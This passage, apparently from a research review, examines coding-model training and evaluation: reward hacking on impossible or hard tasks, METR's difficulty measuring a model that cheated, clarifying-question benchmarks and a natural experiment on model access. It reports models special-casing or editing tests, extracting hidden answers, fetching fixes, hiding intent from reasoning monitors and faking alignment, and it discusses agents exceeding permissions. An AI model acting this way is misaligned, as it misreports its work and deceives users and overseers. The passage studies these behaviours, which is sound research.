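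Training reinforces such shortcuts most strongly on tasks where honest attempts fail. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task and only one passes, by special-casing the test. Under the GRPO formula, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. If six honest attempts had also passed, the shortcut would have got only +0.38. This gives some support to the LessWrong post's claim that hard training tasks cause reward hacking, but it doesn't show that easier tasks would produce a more useful model.

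Hiding the grading tests, as Reflection does, removes the simplest shortcuts, because a model can't tailor its code to tests it can't see. Developers have still found other shortcuts in their own training runs. The blog post *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL* reports that the developers of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 acknowledged that it had learned during training to fetch answers from a server. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose agents looked for answers through unintended routes in their training environments. DeepSeek responded by restricting the agents' access to files and the network.

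### How often models hack hard tasks

GSO is a benchmark in which models have to make real codebases run faster. A patch succeeds if the program still works correctly and gains at least 95% of the speed-up that a human expert achieved. In November 2025, Shetty and Jain described a detector for patches that only appear to do this. They give GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and written criteria for what counts as gaming the benchmark. GPT-5 judges each patch several times, and they take the majority verdict.

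On average, about 30% of a model's attempts were hacks. The correctness tests caught many of them, but hacks that passed these tests made up 18% of all attempts, and as many as 30% for OpenAI's o3. Some patches fitted the test data, and others deleted features to save time. Fewer hacks also met the speed requirement, so they affected GSO's final scores less than you would expect from these rates. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged, which is better for finding false alarms than for finding missed hacks.

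A comparison of about 80 open-weight models gives more direct evidence about the role of training. Researchers gave each model 250 hard Python puzzles and collected ten answers to each. A program searched the answers for code that tampered with Python or with the function checking the answer. Most models hardly ever cheated, and 10 to 15 models accounted for nearly all the hacks. But in every model family, the version that reasons at length before answering cheated more often than the version that doesn't, by a factor of 2.0 to 22.8, with a median of about 3.5. The largest increase was for Phi-4, from 5 hacks in 2,500 answers to 114.

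Reasoning models usually go through RLVR, so the pattern is what one would expect if that training taught them to hack. But reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to find a loophole. In some families, such as GLM-4.6, the two versions are the same model with reasoning switched on or off, so the difference comes from what the model does while reasoning, though training may have shaped that behavior. Reasonably good coding ability doesn't inevitably lead to hacking either. Qwen3-Coder-480B ranked in the middle for puzzles solved honestly and almost never hacked.

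### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

Deciding whether a patch is a hack takes judgement. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that a model can pass only by violating the request. It includes two versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench. In the one-off version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, two tests contradict each other. The instructions tell the model to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is faulty.

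On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. Cheating was much rarer on the LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time in the one-off version. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, despite being told not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including code that special-cased a test or made comparisons always return true.

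A programmer might reasonably trust a test over a description when the two disagree, so the wording of the request matters. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions said only to implement the description and not to modify the tests. Telling it to stop and explain any faulty test reduced this to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks, changing the wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a person reduced GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Opus 4.1.

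Much of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore depended on whether they had an accepted way to report failure. This is consistent with how training is scored, since stopping to report a problem scores no better than a wrong fix.

The SWE-bench half of the benchmark also has faulty tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) dropped 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones, about one in six overall, because the benchmark's changes had broken the test files themselves. Small differences between models on this half therefore mean little.

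Recent scores for the LiveCodeBench half come from Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, who tested three Claude models in November 2026.

| Model | One-off tasks cheated | All impossible tasks cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

These figures can't be compared with GPT-5's 2.9%, because Ghosh gave the models tools and a different number of submissions. Every cheat in the study special-cased a test, and no model passed a conflicting task, which a single special case can't satisfy. Repeated failure did not seem to trigger the cheating, since 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined came before the model had run any tests.

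Ghosh also found that the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats when asked for a final report, but that Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 when they weren't asked. A programmer can apparently learn a good deal by asking what the model changed and why. Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to special-case tests reduced its cheats on 60 tasks from 22 to 1.

Adding a sentence to the instructions can also increase cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used similar problems, each with one faulty test and an instruction not to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In the 84 cases where it saw another agent's cheat succeed, it reported the faulty test every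 time.

### What hacking does to a capability measurement

METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In METR's standard harness, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

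| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, where data matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust.

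Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Depending on the scoring rule, the newer model is either no better than an older rival or more than 20 times ahead of it. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

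The problem extends beyond METR's tasks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

On public benchmarks, models may be able to find an existing fix instead of writing their own. Cursor, which makes a code editor, compared scores on SWE-bench Pro in an open environment and in a sealed one without network access or later project history. *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% in the open environment to 73.0% in the sealed one, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same in both environments. In the open environment, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions.

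A sealed environment may also block legitimate research, such as reading documentation, so hacking may not explain the whole drop in scores. When a model does gain points by looking up fixes or recalling memorised answers, the gap between its score and its usefulness widens, but the model does not become worse at fixing code on its own.

### The missing-column test

The best-known claim that coding models have become worse in absolute terms comes from Jamie Twiss's guest article *AI coding assistants are getting worse*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. Twiss argued that the quality of the main models levelled off during 2025 and then started to decline. He wrote that older models tended to fail visibly, with a syntax error or a crash, while newer ones produced code that ran but was subtly wrong. He sometimes went back to older models for this reason.

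Twiss supported the claim with a small test. He wrote a program that reads a table of data and adds 1 to the values in a column that doesn't exist. He then gave the resulting error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. The data is missing, so no code can solve this problem, and the useful response is to point that out.

By his count, GPT-4 was helpful in all ten trials, usually by adding a check that would expose the missing column. GPT-4.1 printed the list of available columns in nine of its ten trials, so that the user could see what was wrong. Every time, GPT-5 used each row's number in the table plus 1, so the program ran without an error but filled the new column with meaningless numbers.

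The difference between ten results out of ten and none is far too large to be chance, so GPT-5 did handle this request worse than GPT-4. But all ten trials used the same request, so they show how consistently each model responds to it, not how it handles other requests. The result could come from a general habit of hiding failures or from a quirk of this example.

The demand for code only may also have affected the result, because it ruled out the simplest way to report the problem. In three of its ten answers, GPT-4 ignored the demand and explained that the column was probably missing. A newer model that follows instructions more strictly would look worse here for that reason alone. GPT-5 cheated much less on ImpossibleBench when it could flag a task for a person, which suggests that it might have reported the missing column if the request had allowed it. A fairer test would use many such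 errors, vary the wording of the request, and include repairable errors to check whether the older models give up more often.

Twiss attributes the problem mainly to training models on whether users accept their code, not to benchmarks. He argues that inexperienced users accept code that runs, so models learn to produce code that runs. Test-based training could teach the same habit when the tests check only that a program finishes. His comparison of released models can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models differ in many other ways. It also predates several generations of OpenAI's models.

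### Whether newer models hack less

Developers reply that their models have become more honest about such failures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said both were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts on agentic tasks that are particularly susceptible to them. ImpossibleBench, which has one author at Anthropic, found a smaller improvement. On its one-off SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4's cheating rate was about 31% lower than Sonnet 3.7's, and Opus 4.1's was about 23% lower.

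Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.1, which describes the model's testing and risks, also reports results on impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues point out that the card doesn't explain how Anthropic built or scored these tasks, which makes the results hard to compare with anyone else's. Cheating rates on tasks chosen to encourage cheating also don't show how often a model suppresses errors or invents data in a user's own project, where there may be no tests.

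According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL*, OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model cheated and would even fabricate research results on some complex tasks.

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared successive models on SWE-bench Pro. AI judges read the records of passing attempts and counted one as a hack only if they found evidence that the model had deliberately used a forbidden method that affected its grade. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges gave the same labels to all 31.

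| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed hack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

Hacking rose steeply in both companies' models and then fell just as steeply, mostly because models stopped copying fixes from the project's history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not ensure that every model had the same access to that history and to the internet. The newest models may have hacked less because they had fewer opportunities. The smaller set of passed tasks explains little of the fall, since Fable 5 still had a hacking rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

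Results on other kinds of task are less reassuring. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and all seven agents took some of them. Hacking rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points on average. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers fields including coding, mathematics and office work, concludes that current frontier models "retain a high propensity to cheat". Rates have therefore fallen between some pairs of models on some tasks, but not as a steady trend.

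A lower measured rate could also mean a model has become better at hiding what it does. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues, who used a second model to read an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. When they added this monitor's verdict to the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept hacking but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less of it.

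### Whether learned hacking spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that hacks a model learned in real production coding environments could lead to misbehaviour well beyond code, according to Ghosh's summary. *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL* reports that the side effects included concealing safety hazards and pretending to share the developers' aims.

The researchers limited the spread by changing the training instructions to present exploiting the tests as acceptable in that setting, a method they call inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model rewarded for doing something its instructions forbid may learn to disregard what people want in general, and permitting the behaviour makes that less likely. With this change the side effects nearly vanished, but the model hacked the coding tasks as often as before. Anthropic has since used the method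 in training Claude models. Preventing special-cased code requires other remedies, such as better tests or a reward that penalises the hack.

Cheating can also carry over from one problem to the next within a single conversation, without any training. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents worked on two problems in a row. Of those that had seen another agent's cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

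## Following instructions, asking questions and staying within the request

A model that never cheats can still be a poor assistant if it guesses what a vague request means, forgets a requirement or does work that nobody wanted. How much these failures matter depends on what programmers ask for, and their requests look quite different from benchmark tasks.

### What programmers ask for

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examines 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in editors made by JetBrains, the researchers' employer. A language model sorted the engineers' roughly 14,000 messages and the tasks in SWE-bench Pro into the same 16 kinds of request. New features and bug fixes together made up 93.8% of the benchmark (54.7% and 39.1%) and 44.8% of the engineers' messages (18.9% and 25.9%).

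The researchers looked most closely at sessions with at least three messages, which made up a third of the total. In these, 9.7% of the messages were general programming questions, and 6.1% were questions about how the project's own code worked. In other messages, engineers asked the agent to plan a change, review code, run commands or refactor (restructure code without changing what it does). They also switched between these kinds of request, for example by requesting a feature, then asking about existing behaviour, then asking for a review.

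Their first message in a session averaged 30.7 words and later ones 16 to 19, compared with 195 words for an issue in SWE-bench. Half of the sessions consisted of a single message, so benchmarks that give the model one message reflect a common situation, but that message is unusually long and complete.

The categories are approximate. When three models sorted the same 100 sessions, they agreed on about 76% of the labels, and nobody checked those against human labels. The mix also depends on the product. In SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, planning and requests to run commands were the most common. JetBrains' percentages therefore describe JetBrains' users, and Slinko and colleagues argue that no single mix is realistic for everyone.

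Models aren't necessarily bad at the kinds of request that benchmarks leave out. Few benchmarks reward models for answering questions about how code works, but models can evidently do this fairly well. In a small check in the same study, the researchers added 454 such questions to tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and four models answered between 69.8% (GPT-5.4 Mini) and 83.0% (GPT-5.6 Terra) of them correctly. OpenAI's Sol model both wrote the questions and judged the answers, but scripts confirmed that the code contained the evidence for each one.

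### Why complete training tasks give no reason to ask

In test-based training, a model gets no reward for asking a clarifying question that nobody answers, so on a vague task it scores better by guessing. Suppose the request to fix the leap-year bug doesn't specify what should happen to 29 February in a non-leap year, and the hidden tests accept only one of two sensible answers. A model that picks one at random and implements it correctly would get an average reward of 0.5, so training would teach it to guess.

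Discarding vague tasks, as Reflection does, avoids teaching this, but the model then gets no practice in noticing missing information. If a person or program answered the model's questions during training, a model that asked about the leap-year bug would pass nearly every time, while one that guessed would still pass only half the time.

The same problem arises when the model should stop early. A programmer who wants to see a plan before any code changes needs the model to write the plan and wait. If the reward depends only on the final patch, an attempt that ends with an excellent plan scores the same as one that does nothing.

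If this reasoning is right, models trained mostly on fully specified tasks will ask too few questions. Other parts of post-training, such as practice on conversations, could make up for this, but whether they do has to be measured.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mainly by removing details such as code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user and answered questions using only the information in the full issue.

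The six models in the study went ahead without asking any questions when the instructions did not mention them. When required to ask, all six solved significantly more of the shortened issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In a second experiment, each model received either a full or a shortened issue and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral instruction told the model that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told it that asking was critical to success. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

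| Model | Shortened issues with no question, neutral instruction (%) | Shortened issues with no question, strong instruction (%) | Full issues with a needless question, strong instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 100 | 0 |

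Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 had comparable scores on SWE-bench, but Qwen never asked a question, while Sonnet 4 was the best at telling the two kinds of issue apart. A SWE-bench score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will ask questions. There is also no clear decline across the Sonnet series. With the neutral instruction, Sonnet 4 missed far fewer of the shortened issues than Sonnet 3.5, although Sonnet 3.5 judged more issues correctly with moderate encouragement (84% versus 74%).

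Qwen 3 Coder was also rigid when it had to ask questions. It sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer, and then searched the code for those files anyway. Vijayvargiya and colleagues thought it was following a set procedure for SWE-bench-style issues. They suggest that training should not prioritise task completion alone, but they trained no models, so their results can't show that rewarding task completion caused the habit.

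Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested newer models on harder gaps. They took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 from a collection of database queries, and had annotators put three to five gaps into each task. Some gaps are missing facts, such as the value a program should use when it can't read its input. Others are ambiguous or contradictory requirements. Many become visible only after the model has started work.

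The model can put questions to a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. If a question is about one of the gaps, the tool supplies the missing information; otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. The table shows results for the software tasks, which a model passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information (%) | Passed when it had to ask (%) | Gaps resolved by asking (%) | Questions that were relevant (%) |
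|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

The fall in the pass rate makes the models look worse than they are. Every gap is essential and almost impossible to guess, so a model that misses one fails the whole task. A model with an 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a typical task only 41% of the time, and few real requests contain four such gaps. The share of gaps resolved is more informative, but no model resolved much more than a third.

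Asking everything is no solution either, because each question costs the user time. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the model resolves, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. On the software tasks, the four models scored between 29.9% and 41.1%.

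The database tasks show most clearly that solving a task and knowing when to ask are separate skills. With full information, the models passed between 86.0% and 90.7% of the tasks. When they had to ask for some of it, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39.3%.

The models also failed in different ways. An AI judge that read more than 3,600 failed attempts found that the GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs and seldom noticed a gap, while Claude often did notice. In 45% of the failures the judge attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. We would expect this from training that can reward a doubtful patch but never rewards admitting to being stuck.

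### Working with a user over several messages

Users who leave out details at the start may supply them later, after seeing what the model has done. Slinko and colleagues tested a simple version of this by splitting 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into up to three consecutive messages, keeping every requirement and copying technical details word for word. They ran four models three times on both the original and the split versions. Splitting roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeated runs. The researchers did not test for statistical significance, so they may have missed small effects, but spreading a task over several messages evidently did not make success rates collapse.

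Models have much more trouble with a more realistic user. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, adapts 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and a set of refactoring tasks. A language model plays the user, based on the most common type in SWE-chat, an experienced developer who writes short messages, cares about exact details and keeps finding fault. The simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the coding model's code, and reveals further requirements one at a time. At the end, the original checks grade the result.

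| Model | Solved with a full description (%) | Solved in conversation (%) | 95% interval for conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 20.2 to 34.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 18.5 to 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 12.1 to 24.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 9.9 to 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 13.2 to 25.7 |

The two models that did best with full descriptions also did best in conversation, so skill at benchmark tasks still seems to help there, but less. Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by 29 percentage points with full descriptions and by only 8 in conversation, where their intervals overlap. This resembles a usefulness gap, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 75 tasks, with only one run of each on the full descriptions.

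Not finding out what the user wanted was rarely the reason the models failed. By the end of the conversation, the code from GPT-5.5 and both Claude models addressed more than 90% of the user's goals on average, according to an AI judge. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed attempts. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes, and another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier but the model never implemented. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. Many programmers complain that models forget earlier instructions, and a benchmark with a single message can't detect this problem.

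Part of the drop may come from the simulated user. In about 12% of the labels, the user had never mentioned a requirement that the checks enforced. The researchers also tried a more neutral user, who gave requirements more freely. With this user, Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for the fault-finding user in the same set-up and 50.7% with the written description. Most of the loss therefore remained, possibly because the simulated user passes on exact names and formats less reliably than a written specification does. This would also explain why the JetBrains experiment, which copied such details word for word, found no similar drop.

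The choice of model to play the user, like the choice of harness, can change a score by several points. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 inspected the code more often and gave more detailed criticism.

*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, stays closer to real conversations. Its 109 tasks come from 11,260 recorded coding sessions, and its simulated user has the original user's intentions and corrects the model when needed. Stronger models generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections, which counts against the idea that models become harder to work with as they become more capable. *SWE-Journey* (2026) extends the approach to longer jobs and to four types of user, also based on real interactions.

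Conversation adds expense even when it works; in *SWE-INTERACT*, the cost per task rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.5 for the four models with known prices. A programmer who has to give the same requirements in seven messages also spends time writing them and reading the replies, which a success rate does not measure.

### Whether training can teach a model to ask

If models ask too few questions because training doesn't reward asking, rewarding it should help. Trinh and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model much smaller than the leading ones. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each attempt, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had discovered.

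Suppose a task has four gaps, and the model asks about three of them and also asks two irrelevant questions. Its reward is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45, while a model that asks nothing gets 0. If the reward depended only on the tests, both attempts would get 0 because the fourth gap makes the task fail, and training would not favor the one that nearly succeeded.

The researchers trained one model on 120 software tasks and another on 120 database tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Both models resolved more gaps and asked a larger share of relevant questions. They also passed more tasks, although the reward did not directly include passing. Each model also asked better questions on the kind of task it had not been trained on, so the models probably had not just memorised what to ask in one kind of task.

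Every request in the experiment was incomplete, so the results do not show whether the trained models would avoid asking questions when a request was complete. Rewarding a model for asking questions can also teach it to ask unnecessary ones. A better training set would mix complete and incomplete requests, as *Ambig-SWE* does to test whether models can tell them apart.

This is still some of the best evidence for neglect. Ordinary coding benchmarks don't measure the skill of asking good questions, leading models are poor at it, and a small amount of training improves it. Trinh and colleagues blame the way developers train models. They argue that current training rewards completed tasks and answers that people prefer, but doesn't penalise a model for "confidently solving the wrong problem". Their experiment shows that a new reward can improve the skill, but they did not compare a model's questions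 before and after ordinary test-based training, so it does not show that the old reward damaged the skill.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) takes a related approach to software tasks. It measures which kinds of missing information most affect a model's success and which questions users can answer, then uses the results to design a reward for clarifying questions. This reward could discourage a model from asking for details that the user doesn't know or that the model could find in the code.

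Reinforcement learning can also make models follow written instructions more closely when the reward checks whether they did. The Surge study and the small-edit training by Zhu and colleagues are examples, and in both a program could measure the quality being rewarded. Such a check is harder to write for instructions like "follow the style of the surrounding code" or "don't make this more complicated than it has to be".

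### When the reward favours speed

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different reward, shows both how training can neglect a quality and how it can remove one. The researchers trained three models on about 1,000 competitive-programming problems to write programs that are fast as well as correct. In the most successful version, a program earned the full reward only if it passed the tests and ran fast enough compared with human-written programs.

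The table shows two training runs of Qwen 2.5 32B. A program counts as fast if it is correct and ranks in the faster half of the human solutions. The comparison starts after 1,000 training steps because before that the models were mostly learning the answer format.

| Reward | Correct after 1,000 steps (%) | Correct after 10,000 steps (%) | Correct and fast after 1,000 steps (%) | Correct and fast after 10,000 steps (%) |
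|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 49.2 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 21.1 |
| Tests and speed | 46.1 | 55.7 | 23.4 | 39.6 |

With the tests-only reward, the model kept getting better at writing correct programs, but the share that were also fast fell by 1.1 points, a drop small enough to be chance. When the reward also counted speed, that share rose by 16 points and correctness did not suffer. Some of this gain came from better tests, since a third run that used the new tests but did not reward relative speed reached 28.7%. The rest came from the reward. The runs used the same starting model, problems and number of training steps, so this is a controlled example of a quality failing to improve because the reward left it out.

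When Chambon and colleagues tested the models trained with the speed reward on LiveCodeBench, the models tended to leave out parts of the program that took time to run, such as class wrappers. A class wrapper gives other software a fixed way to call the code. If a task requires a class with a particular method, such a model might instead write a bare script that reads the input and prints the answer. The script may be correct and fast, but software that calls the class can't use it.

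The researchers attribute the habit partly to the reward. Running a wrapper takes time, and the training problems accepted programs without one, so leaving it out could only help. They also attribute it to how they fine-tuned the two Qwen models before reinforcement learning, using only reasoning examples and leaving out the ones that teach instruction following. They don't report how often each model dropped a wrapper, and they didn't run a version with the missing examples restored, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed. They confirm the second cause only for the Qwen models. The third model, CWM 32B, started from an already released fine-tuned version.

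For a model meant for everyday use, they recommend either continued training in following instructions or a reward that requires the requested interface. An ordinary test reward already requires that interface when its tests call the code by the name the user gave, but it doesn't enforce instructions that no test depends on.

Another of their experiments shows that training can completely sacrifice something the reward omits. When they dropped correctness from the reward and kept only speed, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up writing no correct programs. Developers of coding models would notice this at once because they measure correctness, but they would take much longer to notice the loss of a quality that none of their tests covers.

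### Doing more than the user asked

Coding models can also do work that the user didn't request. Over-editing is a mild form, since a reviewer can still reject the extra changes. An agent that can run commands may do things that are harder to undo, such as deleting files or using systems the user didn't intend it to use. An agent that does this needs constant supervision, however many tasks it can solve. Raghavendra and colleagues list "over-agentic coding" among the remaining weaknesses of the strongest models in their study, alongside forgotten requirements and technical mistakes.

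Test-based training could plausibly encourage agents to exceed their authority. Suppose an agent lacks permission to read a file it needs. If it stops and asks for access, it fails the task and gets a reward of 0. If it gets around the restriction and the tests pass, it gets 1, unless another part of the training detects and penalises the workaround. But a model might also exceed its authority because it misjudges what the user would allow, or because its instructions describe the limits badly. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks it can't finish without permission, and count how often it stops.

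## What happened when programmers got higher-scoring models

Tests of single habits, such as asking questions or keeping edits small, can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps people get more done in an ordinary week. One way to find out is to take a model away from its users, give it back, and see how their work changes. In June 2026, a US government decision created almost exactly these conditions.

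### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access until 1 July. The strongest Claude model customers could still use was Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated the suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event decides who has the model and when. This avoids a common problem with comparing models in real use, which is that people who choose the strongest model may be more experienced or may save it for their hardest tasks. Either would distort the comparison.

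Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model used. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days and a control group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 around the same time but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. The table tracks the Fable 5 users.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Claude pull requests naming Fable 5 (%) | All pull requests merged within 7 days (%) |
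|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June | not yet released | – | 92.7 |
| 9 to 12 June | available | 82.3 | 94.6 |
| 15 to 30 June | suspended | 0.9 | 91.8 |
| 2 to 15 July | available again | 26.9 | 90.5 |

The merge rate fell when Fable 5 disappeared, but it fell again when Fable 5 came back, so something else must have been changing too. A difference-in-differences design removes changes that affect everyone. For example, the Fable 5 users' merge rate might drop by 3 percentage points when the suspension starts, while the control group's drops by 2 points over the same days. The control group never had Fable 5, so its drop must have another cause. Subtracting that drop gives an estimated 1-point decrease from losing the model. Hua does the same subtraction for the end of the suspension and averages the two estimates.

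In practice, one equation does this for all the pull requests at once:

merged = developer + day + β₀ × (before release) + β₁ × (first access) + β₃ × (restored access) + error

"Merged" is 1 if the pull request was merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. The developer term lets each developer have a different usual merge rate, and the day term accounts for anything that affected everyone on that date. The other three terms apply only to Fable 5 users. Each β is the difference between these users' adjusted merge rate in that period and their rate during the suspension, so the effect of access is (β₁ + β₃) / 2.

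The estimated effect was +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with a slight harm, no effect or a modest benefit.

The term β₀ is a check. It should be close to zero, because the developers had no access to Fable 5 before its release or during the suspension. The estimate was −2.6, with an interval of −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

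Developers with access to Fable 5 also used it for only part of their work. Adjusting for this gives an effect of +2.7 points per pull request that used the model, with an interval of −2.6 to +8.0.

The sample is also narrow. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and 84 of the 297 Fable 5 users opened a pull request with any Claude line during the suspension. When Hua repeated the analysis on all their pull requests, the effect was +0.5 points. It rose to +3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1) when each developer in that larger sample had equal weight, the only version that showed a statistically significant benefit.

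The Fable 5 users did not slow down without the model. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. But Hua had no reliable control group for these counts.

### Five upgrades that developers chose

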